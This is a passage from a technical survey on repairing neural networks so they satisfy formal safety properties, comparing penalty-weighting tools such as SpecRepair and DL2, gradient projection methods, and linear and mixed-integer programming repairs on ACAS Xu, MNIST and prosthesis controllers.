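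The number of boxes can become very large. For a simulated six-input drone system that moves in a vertical plane, the training set grew from about 46,000 boxes to 29 million. About 96 per cent passed by the end of training, and a verifier starting from the same boxes settled the rest in 49 seconds. An earlier controller trained on individual counterexamples took 1.1 hours to verify, and its proved region was about a sixteenth of the size. None of the test systems had more than eight inputs. ACAS Xu has five, so its properties are within this range, but dividing an image classifier's input space in the same way would be impractical.

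For images, a program can instead compute bounds over a small box around each training image. Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, do this while training a network on a series of tasks without replay. A second network, a hypernetwork, generates separate weights for each task. When they kept the training on boxes but replaced the hypernetwork with a penalty on changes to important weights, average accuracy across the tasks fell from 67 to 16 per cent on a set of photographs. Training on boxes from the current task alone evidently does not protect earlier tasks. Using separate weights also requires identifying which task an input belongs to. When the system had to do this itself, accuracy on the same photographs was only 23 per cent.

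Replayed data can also support a guarantee, but a weaker one than a property requires. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use stores of 1,000 to 15,000 old examples to find sets of weights that provably maintain average accuracy on earlier tasks, and *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies certified sets of weights to agents that learn by trial and error. The guarantee must include a margin of error because a sample only estimates the true average. The inequality that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use gives a margin of 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1 point for 15,000, at 95 per cent confidence.

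A more recent approach avoids retraining the shared weights. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, consider a controller that has been proved safe but then encounters a new obstacle. They draw a box around the obstacle and leave the original controller and its safety proof unchanged everywhere else. Inside the box, they first try to repair only the proof, and change a local copy of the controller if that fails. They must also show that the system stays safe whenever it enters or leaves the box. The method succeeded in every test on four control problems with five new obstacles, usually within tens of seconds, while retraining from scratch failed in most cases. The repaired controllers averaged 16.2 per cent less reward than the originals.

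## Repairing several properties with weighted penalties

Stored counterexamples and replayed samples both act through the training loss, so their effect depends on how much each one counts. The most common way to repair several properties together is to add a penalty to the loss for every counterexample that fails. Training then minimises

J(θ) + μ₁ max(0, −m₁(θ)) + … + μₙ max(0, −mₙ(θ)),

where J is the task loss, mᵢ is the margin at counterexample i, and μᵢ is a positive weight. A counterexample that passes adds nothing. One that fails adds the size of its violation multiplied by its weight. The counterexamples can come from different properties.

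### How large a weight has to be

Suppose a network has a single weight θ, the task loss is 2θ², and the property requires θ to be at least 1. The task loss alone has its minimum at θ = 0. With the penalty μ·max(0, 1 − θ) added, the minimum is at θ = μ/4 for μ up to 4 and at θ = 1 for any larger μ. With a squared penalty, μ(1 − θ)², the minimum is at θ = μ/(2 + μ), which is below 1 for every μ.

| Penalty weight μ | θ with the plain penalty | θ with the squared penalty |
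|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.998 |

The plain penalty pushes θ up with a force of μ, however small the violation is. The task loss pulls it back down with a force of 4θ, which is 4 at the limit θ = 1, so a weight of 4 is enough. The squared penalty pushes with a force of 2μ(1 − θ), which shrinks to zero as θ approaches 1, so getting within 0.0001 of the limit takes a weight of about 20,000.

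The threshold of 4 is the condition's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the lowest achievable task loss rises as the condition gets stricter. Nobody knows this number in advance for a real network, so repair tools find a large enough weight by trial and error.

Even with a sufficient weight, gradient descent rarely settles on the limit. With μ = 8 and a step size of 0.01, θ goes from 0.99 to 1.03 and then back to 0.989, so whether the property holds at the end depends on which step is last. Smaller steps reduce the swing, and the loop can also save the weights whenever every condition passes.

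The same example shows how a repaired property can regress. If the next round leaves out the penalty, θ returns to 0, because no other term in the loss opposes the task term. If the next round keeps the penalty but resets its weight to 1, θ falls to 0.25, and the weight has to rise to 4 again to restore the repair.

### SpecRepair step by step

SpecRepair, the tool that Bauer-Marquart and colleagues built, raises the weights automatically:

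1. For each property, a falsifier searches for the input with the lowest margin. Each violated property contributes one counterexample.
2. Every counterexample gets a weight of 1.
3. The network trains on its task data with the penalised loss. If the original data are unavailable, as with ACAS Xu, the tool samples inputs and labels them with the original network.
4. The tool tests every counterexample on its list. It doubles the weight of each one that still fails and returns to step 3, continuing from the current network. When all of them pass, it goes on to step 5.
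5. The falsifier searches again. If it finds nothing, a verifier called ERAN checks the network. Any new counterexample sends the tool back to step 2.

Within a single repair step, SpecRepair protects earlier corrections. A counterexample that passes in step 4 keeps its weight and stays in the loss for the rest of that repair step, so its penalty applies again if training on another point pushes its value back below zero.

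It is less clear whether SpecRepair protects earlier repairs from one step to the next. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues write that retraining uses the counterexamples obtained in the last step, and they do not mention keeping earlier ones. Taken literally, this means that older counterexamples are dropped and any of them could return. In the later formal version, Boetius and colleagues keep a condition for every past counterexample and use SpecRepair's penalty step to satisfy them all. Anyone running the tool should check that the list of counterexamples grows from round to round.

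### How doubling makes two conditions fail in turn

Raising one property's weight reduces the relative influence of the others. If five counterexamples have equal weights and equally long gradients, each contributes 20 per cent of the total weighted gradient length. Raising one weight from 1 to 16 increases that counterexample's share to 80 per cent and reduces the others to 5 per cent each. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales its steps by the size of recent gradients, then responds less to each of the others. Under plain gradient descent, the others contribute as much to each step as before, but a much larger gradient opposes them wherever the gradients conflict.

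The earlier example with two conditions makes this concrete. The score w·x must be at least 1 at a = (1, 1) and at most 0 at b = (1, 0.5). While both conditions fail, a small step of size η on the two penalties changes the margins by about

- η(2μₐ − 1.5μ_b) at a;
- η(1.25μ_b − 1.5μₐ) at b.

Both margins rise only if μ_b is between 1.2 and 1.33 times μₐ. Doubling weights that start equal produces only power-of-two ratios, such as ½, 1 and 2, so the ratio never falls in this range.

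The example in the next table adds a task loss of half the squared length of w, which pulls both components of w towards zero. Each pass trains to the exact minimum, then doubles the penalty weight of whichever condition still fails.

| Pass | μₐ | μ_b | Network weights | Score at a (at least 1) | Score at b (at most 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
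| 3 | 2 | 4 | (−0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | (−0.5, 1.5) | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | (−0.8, 1.6) | 0.8 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | (−1, 2) | 1 | 0 |

From the second pass to the fifth, the two conditions take turns failing, although the loss includes both throughout. The oscillation stops once each condition's penalty weight exceeds its Lagrange multiplier, which is 5 for a and 6 for b.

With b changed to (0.5, 0.5), the conditions contradict each other, and doubling the penalty weights never ends the oscillation. The score at b exceeds its limit by 0.5 after the first pass, the score at a falls short by 1 after the second, and both violations then keep recurring at the same size. By the twentieth pass, the larger penalty weight is 1,024. When the conditions are compatible, the violations shrink from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0 at b and from 0.6 to 0.2 to 0 at a, as they also shrank in the earlier alternation.

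### Turning a logical condition into a penalty

Weights also depend on how a tool measures a violation. DL2 (Fischer, Balunovic and colleagues, 2019) builds its penalty from simple comparisons. According to *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023), its loss for "x is at most y" is max(x − y, 0), "and" adds two losses, and "or" multiplies them.

Property 2 of ACAS Xu requires the clear-of-conflict score y₁ to be no higher than at least one of y₂, y₃, y₄ and y₅. To compute the loss, DL2 multiplies the four amounts by which y₁ exceeds the other scores, while SpecRepair takes the smallest. If y₁ exceeds each of the others by 0.1, the DL2 loss is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, and the SpecRepair loss is 0.1. If y₁ exceeds each by 10, the DL2 loss is 10,000 and the SpecRepair loss is 10.

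The difference matters most near the limit. At an excess of 0.1, SpecRepair's penalty increases with y₁ at a rate of 1, while DL2's increases at a rate of only 0.004. With DL2, a weight that works for a large violation may be 250 times too weak to finish the repair.

DL2 and SpecRepair also penalize conditions joined by "and" differently. Suppose an image of a 5 must score higher as a 5 than as any other digit, but 3 beats it by 0.5 and 8 beats it by 0.4. DL2 adds the two violations, so training works to reduce both. SpecRepair counts only the largest, so training works to reduce the violation for 3 until the one for 8 is larger. Repairing even a single property can therefore cause a small oscillation between the two violations.

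### Removing the harmful part of a gradient

Gradient projection methods handle conflicts between losses without searching for the right weights. They compare the gradient for the new loss with the gradients for older losses and remove the part of the new gradient that would increase the older losses. Researchers developed them for networks that learn several tasks, but a repair loop can treat each property as a task.

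Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced gradient episodic memory (GEM) in 2017. GEM stores some examples from each old task. Before each update, it computes the gradient g for the new task and a gradient gₖ for the stored examples of each old task k. If g·gₖ is zero or more for every k, GEM updates the network with g. Otherwise, it replaces g with the closest vector that meets all these conditions, which it finds by solving a small quadratic program.

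A-GEM, which Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues published in 2019, takes less computation. It draws a random batch from all the stored examples and computes a single average gradient, r. If g·r is negative, it uses

g − (g·r / r·r) r,

which is at right angles to r.

PCGrad (*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains all the tasks together. For each task, it goes through the others in random order and removes any part of that task's gradient that conflicts with theirs. It then adds up the resulting gradients.

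Projection works well on the compatible pair of conditions. After the first correction, the weights are (0.5, 0.5), the condition at a holds exactly, and the score at b is 0.75 too high. The gradient of the violation at b is (1, 0.5). Removing the part that would lower the score at a leaves (0.25, −0.25). Moving against this vector leaves the score at a unchanged and leads straight to the solution (−1, 2), whereas alternating corrections took about 41 cycles to bring the violation below 0.01. However, each projected step lowers the score at b by only a tenth as much as an unprojected step would.

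To first order in the step size, GEM guarantees that the average loss on each old task's stored examples does not rise. PCGrad gives the corresponding guarantee for two tasks, but with three or more, removing a gradient conflict with one task can create a conflict with another. A-GEM protects only the average loss across all old tasks' stored examples. If a step lowers one property's loss by 3 units and raises another's by 1, the average falls and A-GEM allows the step.

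Because real steps are finite, a step along a projected gradient can still raise an old loss. If that loss has a curvature of 10, a step of size 0.01 along a projected gradient of length 1 can raise it by ½ × 10 × 0.01², or 0.0005, which is five times the margin of 0.0001 that repair loops often leave. Momentum and per-weight rescaling can also change the update's direction after the gradient is projected, so the projection should also apply to the final weight change.

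Gradient projection methods also need a change to work for repair. A repaired counterexample has a penalty of zero, so the gradient of its penalty is also zero, and projecting against that gradient does nothing to protect the repair until it fails. Projecting against the gradient of the margin avoids this problem, and it makes sense to do so for every stored counterexample with a small margin.

In the contradictory example, projection reduces the gradient to zero, so training stops with b still violated. Yu and colleagues prove a similar result for PCGrad. With two convex tasks and a small enough step size, it reaches either the best joint solution or a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. A stalled projection therefore indicates conflict at the current weights, although in a deep network other weights may still satisfy both properties.

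### Results on ACAS Xu

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared SpecRepair with DL2 and nRepair. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020) presented nRepair in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*. nRepair repeatedly halves the input region until the verifier clears each part or the part cannot be divided further. For each remaining faulty part, it copies the network and adjusts the outputs of the neurons most responsible for the violation. Gates send inputs from each repaired part to its copy and all other inputs to the original network, so repairs in separate regions cannot interfere with one another.

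Each tool had three hours per case. For DL2, the comparison used the best result from five penalty weights between 0.01 and 0.5. Accuracy is the median agreement with the original network's advisories after a successful repair, and score error is the median difference between the scores.

| Tool | Proved | Failed | Unknown | Timed out | Accuracy | Score error | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
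| SpecRepair | 28 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 99.5% | 0.1 | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 87.6% | 1,996 | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 93.4% | 6.03 | 10,841 s |

The preprint gives the number of cases as both 35 and 36, but its detailed results list 36: property 2 on 33 networks, properties 7 and 8 on one network each, and a combined specification of properties 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 on network N2,9. The totals in the table match this list.

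SpecRepair preserved the original behaviour much better than nRepair, whose loss has no term for the original scores. Dong and colleagues report that their repaired networks agreed with the originals 97.5 per cent of the time on average across ACAS Xu and two image datasets. The lower figure for ACAS Xu may reflect different networks or test inputs.

These results are much less informative about repairing several properties together than the totals make them appear. All 28 of SpecRepair's successes and all 29 of nRepair's were repairs of property 2 alone. Only one case involved several properties, and none of the three tools repaired it.

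Property 8 alone is enough to explain SpecRepair's timeout on that case, so the timeout does not show that the five properties conflict. On the same network, SpecRepair also timed out when repairing only property 8, but it repaired property 2 alone and kept 99.8 per cent accuracy.

Verification may have contributed to the other timeouts. In a separate breakdown of the running time, SpecRepair took a median of 13 seconds to clear counterexamples and 265 seconds for verification. Boetius and colleagues attribute their later success on all 34 networks to improvements in how SpecRepair works with the verifier.

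### Repairing many images at once

The image experiments are a better test of joint repair. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues took an MNIST network with 97.8 per cent accuracy and chose 100 images. For each image, the network had to keep the correct label when every pixel changed by up to 0.03. They repaired these properties one at a time, then in groups of 10 and 25.

| Images repaired together | SpecRepair | Median accuracy after SpecRepair | nRepair |
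|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 of 100 | 96.0% | 84 of 100 |
| 10 | 10 of 10 | 93.1% | 0 of 10 |
| 25 | 3 of 4 | 93.5% | 0 of 4 |

The outcome of the fourth group of 25 is uncertain because the published table lists both an "unknown" and a timeout, giving five outcomes for four groups.

nRepair's failure on every group probably comes from its use of one counterexample to guide each repair. Dong and colleagues argue that a single counterexample is enough because others in the same small region closely resemble it. Ten images of different digits have no such resemblance.

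Boetius and colleagues provide stronger evidence for penalties. They repaired a different MNIST network, with 97 per cent accuracy, on 50 separate groups of 25 images. With a verifier that stopped at the first counterexample, all 50 repairs succeeded, and median accuracy was about 97.5 per cent. They lowered the starting weight from 1 to 1/16 and trained for only a tenth of an epoch at a time. The networks and the verifier setup also differed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the lower starting weight.

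These properties probably conflict less than those of ACAS Xu. Each one requires the network to give the correct label around a training image, which the task loss also rewards, whereas properties 2 and 3 of ACAS Xu push the same score in opposite directions.

Experiments with DL2 show that a fixed weight can be unreliable. DL2 repaired only ten of the 100 single MNIST images. A weight of 0.2 worked for six of them, 0.5 for three, 0.01 for two, 0.05 for one and 0.1 for none. More than one weight worked for only two images. On a CIFAR10 network, however, DL2 repaired all 100 images. SpecRepair repaired only 88, but its median accuracy was higher, at 69.6 per cent against 61.8. Success on one network is therefore weak evidence that a weighting scheme will work on another.

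### Choosing the order and the starting weights

Joint repair is a better default than repairing properties in sequence. If a team repairs property 2 first and then trains only on property 3, the loss no longer includes the penalty for property 2, and training can undo the earlier repair, as happened with θ. Sequential repair is reasonable only if the old counterexamples stay in the loss, which makes the final rounds effectively joint repair. Neither Bauer-Marquart and colleagues nor Boetius and colleagues report a sequential repair of the same groups, so this advice rests more on the mechanism than on a direct comparison.

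Adding properties one at a time can still help with diagnosis, because it shows which addition first causes trouble. Properties that have never failed should be in the loss from the start, through replayed samples.

The penalty for a property with many stored counterexamples can also outweigh the penalty for one with few. Dividing each property's starting weight by its number of counterexamples corrects this.

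Resetting every weight at the start of a round, as SpecRepair does, prevents weights raised in earlier rounds from dominating the loss, but it also repeats work. In the two-condition example, resetting both weights to 1 means going through all six passes again, with both conditions failing along the way, while starting with both at 8 solves the problem in one pass. If the old weights are kept, however, training may largely ignore new counterexamples until their weights catch up. A new point that starts at 1 needs six doublings to match old points with weights of 64.

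A sensible compromise keeps the old weights, starts new points at the median of those weights, and halves the weight of any point that has passed by a comfortable margin for several rounds. Boetius and colleagues recommend adjusting the starting weight to the size of the violations, which they expect to improve the repaired network's performance more than changing the program that searches for counterexamples.

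### Telling a poor weighting from a true conflict

When several properties keep failing, raising the weights further is rarely the most informative next step. The following tests narrow down the cause:

1. **Compare the properties on paper.** If their input regions overlap and no output is allowed by both at some shared input, no network can satisfy them. For box-shaped regions, this means comparing the limits on each input number. Properties 2 and 3 pass this test because their distance ranges do not overlap.
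2. **Repair each property alone, starting from the same network.** If one of them fails by itself, as property 8 did on N2,9, the joint failure says little about conflict.
3. **Train on the penalties without the task loss.** If the total reaches zero, some weights satisfy all the stored conditions. The network may be useless for its task, but the conditions are compatible, and the trouble lies in the weighting, the training or the cost to the task. With the contradictory pair above and equal weights of 1, the total never falls below 0.5.
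4. **Repeat the repair with smaller steps, longer training and different counterexamples.** A change in the outcome points to the training procedure.

Boetius and colleagues found an example of the last kind when they repaired a network with 20 hidden neurons that predicts whether two particles will collide. Each specification contained ten robustness properties, and between 88 and 90 per cent of the repairs succeeded, depending on the search program. In some failures, the penalty step could not clear the counterexamples from one search program but could clear those from another. They saw no sign that any loop ran for an exceptionally large number of rounds. Failed repairs either ran out of time or got stuck while clearing a list of known points.

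If the total penalty stays above zero in the third test, a larger network is worth trying before weakening the specification, because a small network may be unable to satisfy all the properties at once even if they are compatible in principle. A positive total does not prove that the network is too small, since gradient training can get stuck even when a solution exists. On small enough problems, a constraint solver can sometimes prove that no solution exists.

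## Replacing the penalty with hard constraints on the weights

A constraint solver can also carry out the repair itself. Unlike a penalty, a hard constraint never allows a violation in exchange for a lower task loss, so there are no penalty weights to choose. If Δ is the list of weight changes, the problem is to

minimise ‖Δ‖, subject to a margin of at least zero at every recorded counterexample.

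Here ‖Δ‖ is the size of the change, commonly measured as the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm) or the largest absolute change (the L∞ norm). A complete solver that finishes either returns weights that meet every condition or proves that no such weights exist.

### Solving the two conditions together

In the earlier example, the weights start at (0, 0), and the conditions on the scores at a = (1, 1) and b = (1, 0.5) are

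- w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1;
- w₁ + 0.5w₂ ≤ 0.

Subtracting the second condition from the first gives 0.5w₂ ≥ 1, so w₂ must be at least 2. The second condition then requires w₁ to be −1 or lower. Every solution changes each weight by at least as much as (−1, 2) does, so this is the smallest change under either norm. A single solve finds it, whereas alternating corrections took about 41 cycles to get close.

In the contradictory version, where b is (0.5, 0.5), the solver reports that the problem is infeasible. Many solvers can also return a small subset of conditions that conflict with one another, so an engineer with thousands of counterexamples knows which ones to examine.

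Solvers usually tolerate violations of about a millionth, so building a margin into the conditions is safer. Requiring at least 1.01 at a and at most −0.01 at b moves the solution to (−1.03, 2.04).

### Why the last layer gives a linear problem

For a fixed input, the earlier layers of a network produce a fixed list of numbers h. The last layer multiplies h by its weight matrix W and adds constants, so changing W by Δ changes the outputs by Δh. Because h is known, a condition such as y₁ ≤ y₂ becomes a linear inequality in Δ. Minimising the L1 or L∞ norm of Δ under such inequalities is a linear program, which standard solvers handle efficiently.

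*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. An input of (3, 4) produces hidden values of 0 and 2 and outputs of −2 and 2, and the repair must make the first output at least as high as the second. Let u and v be the changes to the weights that connect the second hidden neuron to the two outputs. The new outputs are −2 + 2u and 2 + 2v, so the repair requires u − v ≥ 2. The smallest L∞ change is u = 1 and v = −1. This makes both outputs 0, and the tie could still produce the wrong label, so this repair also needs a margin.

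Changes to an earlier layer pass through ReLU neurons, which may switch on or off as the weights change. If two layers change at once, the conditions also contain products of unknowns. Goldberger and colleagues allow changes to only one layer. For a hidden layer, they build a new network whose inputs are the weight changes and use a verifier to check whether some change of size δ or less corrects the output. They then find the smallest such δ by binary search. The new network needs one copy of the later layers for every faulty point, so verification soon takes a lot of computation.

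### Correcting a growing list of points

Goldberger and colleagues run this repair in a loop. They add each counterexample the verifier finds to a list, and the solver computes the smallest change to the original network that corrects every point on the list. Because each solve starts from the original weights, the changes do not accumulate over the rounds. No listed point can fail again as long as the solve succeeds.

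They tried the loop on one ACAS Xu network. The first two repairs each changed a single weight and the third changed two, all by about 0.003 or less. The counterexamples were far apart, which suggests the violation was widespread. After several days they stopped the run while the verifier was checking the third repaired network. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* describes this as repairing only three points in a few days, and contrasts it with its own method, which repaired the same network in under 30 seconds. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the slow step was verifying the whole property, which the faster method did not attempt.

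A second experiment shows how much the smallest weight change can disturb other behaviour. Goldberger and colleagues trained an MNIST network to give unexpected labels to 100 secret images, as a watermark to prove ownership. They computed the smallest change to the last layer that would alter the labels of some of these images.

| Labels changed together | Average accuracy, L∞ | Average accuracy, L1 | Worst accuracy, L1 |
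|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | 87% | 94% | 56% |
| 3 | 71% | 86% | 53% |
| 5 | 59% | 86% | 51% |
| 25 | 9% | not tested | not tested |
| 100 | 5% | not tested | not tested |

The L∞ norm measures only the largest change to any weight, so the solver changes almost all of them. Under the L1 norm it may change just one, which usually does less damage but is occasionally disastrous. These figures probably overstate the damage from ordinary repair, since the changes worked against labels the network had been trained to give.

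In one L1 run, changing the labels of five watermark images also changed the labels of 75 others, with no significant loss of accuracy. The network had learned the original labels of those 75 images earlier, and no constraint covered them.

### Linear programs for hidden layers and whole regions

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* changes the architecture so that the output is linear in the weights of a single hidden layer too. The weights of a ReLU network determine both which neurons are on and what values those neurons pass forward. The method separates these effects by making two copies of the network. The first keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are on. The second computes the output using those on-off states. Changing one layer of the second copy cannot switch any neuron on or off, so the output changes linearly.

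The same construction can protect infinitely many inputs. If the allowed outputs form a convex set, then within a linear region, where no neuron switches, the output is allowed everywhere as long as it is allowed at the corners. In one example, the output must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5, but the network outputs −1 at x = 1 and x = 1.5. A neuron switches at x = 1, so it is enough to constrain the output at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Changing a single weight by −0.2 moves the outputs at these points to −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7, which also brings every output in between within the bounds.

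The experiments compared the method's drawdown with that of fine-tuning on the same points or on samples from the same regions.

| Repair | Linear programming | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 752 misclassified photographs | 5.3% in the best layer | 13.4% or 15.4%, depending on the settings |
| 100 lines from a clear digit to a foggy one | 2.4% or 5.9%, depending on the layer | 3.2% or 31.4%, depending on the settings |
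| Ten slices of an ACAS Xu region | 0% | 11.9% |

With good settings, fine-tuning came close to linear programming on the foggy digits. It also corrected more foggy images outside the repair set, but it gave no guarantee for the points between its samples.

In the ACAS Xu repair, the guarantee covered less than the full property. Property 8 applies to a five-dimensional region, but the program that finds linear regions could handle only two dimensions on a network of this size, so the repair covered ten two-dimensional slices. Property 8 also allows either of two advisories. A linear program cannot express that choice, so at each corner the repair required whichever of the two the original network had scored better.

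The solver found a last-layer repair for all ten slices, and the whole process took 21 seconds. The repaired network made no mistakes on 5,466 test points that the original had handled correctly. Of another 5,466 points that had violated property 8 outside the encoded slices, it corrected 5,176 and left 290 wrong, so the property still failed. In Bauer-Marquart and colleagues' work, SpecRepair timed out on property 8 because it had the harder task of repairing and proving the property over its whole region.

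### Mixed-integer programs for either-or conditions

A mixed-integer program can express both kinds of choice that a linear program cannot: whether a neuron is on or off, and which of several conditions an output meets. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, use one to repair a single layer of an ordinary network. Suppose a neuron receives z, which must lie between l and u, and outputs r. The program adds a variable s that can only be 0 or 1 and requires

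r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ z − l(1 − s) and r ≤ us.

If s = 1, these conditions force r to equal z, so the neuron is on. If s = 0, they force r to be 0. The solver chooses s for every affected neuron at every sample. Repairing the last of three hidden layers, with 32 neurons and 150 samples, can require 4,800 such choices.

The program minimises the sum of the squared error on the samples and the largest weight change. It includes the error because a small weight change is not a safeguard by itself.

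Majd and colleagues applied this to a network that controls the ankle of a lower-leg prosthesis. They imposed three requirements: a limit on the ankle angle, a limit on how much it can change between time steps, and a ban on certain combinations of thigh and ankle angles. The table compares repair efficacy with introduced bugs, averaged over 50 runs. Efficacy is the percentage of violating samples that the repair corrected. These must be samples outside the repair set, because the constraints guarantee that every sample inside it is corrected.

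| Method | Angle limit: efficacy / introduced bugs | Rate limit: efficacy / introduced bugs | Banned combinations: efficacy / introduced bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer repair | 99% / 0.09% | 98% / 0.19% | 93% / 0.11% |
| Retraining | 98% / 0.65% | 98% / 0.28% | 76% / 0.12% |
| Fine-tuning | 97% / 0.95% | 88% / 2.47% | 72% / 0.27% |
| REASSURE | 97% / 0% | 19% / 85% | No solution |

Mixed-integer repair had its clearest advantage over retraining on the banned combinations, where it corrected 93 per cent of violations and retraining corrected 76 per cent. It introduced about as many new faults there as retraining did. On the rate limit, the difference between the two methods is smaller than the variation between runs. Mixed-integer repair took longer than retraining on all three tasks, averaging two to eight minutes.

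Constraints on samples therefore did not eliminate regression even in a single repair. Majd and colleagues propose adding a verifier to find the remaining violations, but their loop, as printed, passes only the newest counterexamples to the next repair. Earlier counterexamples are no longer constrained, so the network can fail on them again. If the loop ends, the final network is still safe, because the verifier has proved it safe. Adding new counterexamples to the old list, as Goldberger and colleagues do, would keep the earlier constraints in place.

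### Local patches

REASSURE, Fu and Li's repair method, adds a correcting network for each faulty linear region. The correction covers the whole region, not just the counterexample, and is meant to have almost no effect elsewhere. In their ACAS Xu test, the method broke no correct regions.

Majd and colleagues report less favourable results. REASSURE introduced no bugs when repairing the angle limit, but its corrections produced large control signals inside the repaired regions. On the rate limit, it made 85 per cent of previously safe test samples fail, which is hard to reconcile with a local repair. Majd and colleagues contacted REASSURE's developers to check that they had set up the repair correctly, but the result comes from a single application. It may have arisen because the method is poorly suited to a limit that depends on the network's own previous outputs.

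Two patches can also interfere if they cover the same inputs. Suppose the network outputs 1.5 on some inputs. One property limits the output to 1.2, so its patch subtracts 0.3. Another limits it to 1, so a patch designed for the original network subtracts 0.5. Each patch works alone, but together they lower the output to 0.7, which would violate a third property that requires at least 0.9. Designing the second patch for the patched network avoids this, because it then subtracts only 0.2. Later patches therefore need to account for earlier ones and for every property that applies where they overlap.

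### Returning to areas that a repair has broken

*REGLO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) directly addresses new violations outside the repaired areas. It repairs global robustness, which requires the outputs for any two sufficiently similar inputs in a region to differ by at most ε. If a pair breaks this rule, the network's output must change steeply somewhere between the two inputs. The method searches for linear regions that are too steep, then computes the smallest last-layer change that makes all of them satisfy the limit.

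This change can make the network too steep in other regions, so each iteration searches again for faulty regions and solves for the old and new ones together. Fu and colleagues prove that the loop ends for ReLU networks if the search is exhaustive, because changing only the last layer leaves the finitely many linear regions in place and a repaired region stays on the list of regions to solve for. The printed procedure also limits the list's length, and the limit must be large enough to hold every region that becomes faulty during the process.

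The proof requires that the constraints can be satisfied at every solve. For global robustness they always can, because setting all the last-layer weights to zero makes the output constant and therefore robust. A network with constant output is useless, so the method looks for the smallest weight change that satisfies the constraints.

Fu and colleagues also bound the damage from one iteration. Outside the repaired areas, the difference between two outputs can exceed ε by at most

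2L‖Δ‖‖X‖,

where L limits how quickly the last hidden layer's values can change and ‖X‖ is the size of the largest input. With L = 10, a weight change of size 0.01 and inputs of size 1, the excess could reach 0.2. If ε is 0.01, that is twenty times the permitted difference, so the bound alone is too loose to protect a property.

In practice, exhaustive search is often too slow. One credit-risk network was required to change its output by no more than 0.01 when only a person's age changed. Fu and colleagues found faulty areas by random sampling and repaired 30 of them. The largest difference that an attack could find fell from 1.31 to 0.028, which still broke the 0.01 limit, and accuracy fell from 76.6 to 75.6 per cent. On three security datasets with 7 to 25 input features, the repaired networks did satisfy their properties.

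### Repairing the features instead of the final layers

The linear-programming methods mostly change a network's final layers. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* that this often damages classifications that were already correct. Their tool, ProRepair, freezes the final layers and changes the earlier ones, which compute the features that the final layers use.

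For each faulty input, ProRepair looks for features that the final layers would map to an allowed output. The set of all such features, called the preimage, is impractical to compute exactly. ProRepair instead starts with a small box around the input's current features and calculates a guaranteed lower bound on each output condition throughout the box. If any bound is negative, it moves the box in the direction that should raise that bound and recalculates. Once no bound is negative, every point in the box is guaranteed to map to an allowed output. Gradient descent then adjusts the earlier layers until the input's features move into the box or a check shows that the output is already correct.

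To repair a whole region, ProRepair repeats three steps:

1. Use linear bounds to estimate the worst input in the region, and repair it if it is a real counterexample.
2. Verify the region on the new weights.
3. If verification fails, split the region in two and return to the first step with the smaller regions.

The method splits the input dimension with the greatest estimated effect on the unproved conditions, taking the width of the region into account. Ma and colleagues call this property refinement. Splitting stops when every part passes or there are more than 10,000 parts.

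ProRepair repairs the network by gradient descent, without hard constraints on the weights, and its guarantee comes from verification. Each round trains only on the current counterexamples, so an earlier correction can fail again. ProRepair would detect this because it checks every part of every region after each round, including the parts that have already passed.

Ma and colleagues compared point repair methods on an MNIST network, using 100 corrupted images at a time. The table shows the results averaged over 15 kinds of corruption. APRNN is a 2023 linear-programming method that keeps the ordinary network architecture.

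| Method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on other corrupted images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 96.3% | 75.3% | – |
| ProRepair | 95.6% | 88.1% | 1.6 s |
| *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* | 93.8% | 76.7% | 5.1 s |
| APRNN | 93.4% | 80.3% | 99.8 s |
| REASSURE | 96.3% | 75.4% | 1,921 s |

REASSURE lost no accuracy on clean images but barely helped with similar corrupted ones. This is what we would expect from a local method, unlike its result on the prosthesis.

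Repair by linear programming reduced accuracy far more on some larger networks. One traffic-sign network had a backdoor that made it misclassify any image containing a hidden pattern. Its accuracy on normal images was 97.5 per cent before repair. Repairing it to classify 50 images with the pattern correctly reduced this accuracy to 23.0 per cent with the method from *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, 19.8 per cent with APRNN and 97.3 per cent with ProRepair.

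On ACAS Xu, ProRepair repaired all 36 networks for property 2, and APRNN repaired eight. ProRepair took between 0.9 and 21 seconds per network and ended with 22 to 445 parts. Ma and colleagues required "clear of conflict" to have the lowest score, which is stricter than the original property's requirement that it not have the highest. They did not report how closely the repaired networks agreed with the originals or whether other properties, such as property 3, still held.

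ProRepair also scales to regions with many more dimensions than APRNN does, because APRNN has to list every corner of a region. A box with 16 varying inputs has 65,536 corners. ProRepair succeeded in 41 of 50 repairs with 160 varying inputs on CIFAR-10, and in 49 of 50 when all 784 pixels of an MNIST image could change by a very small amount.

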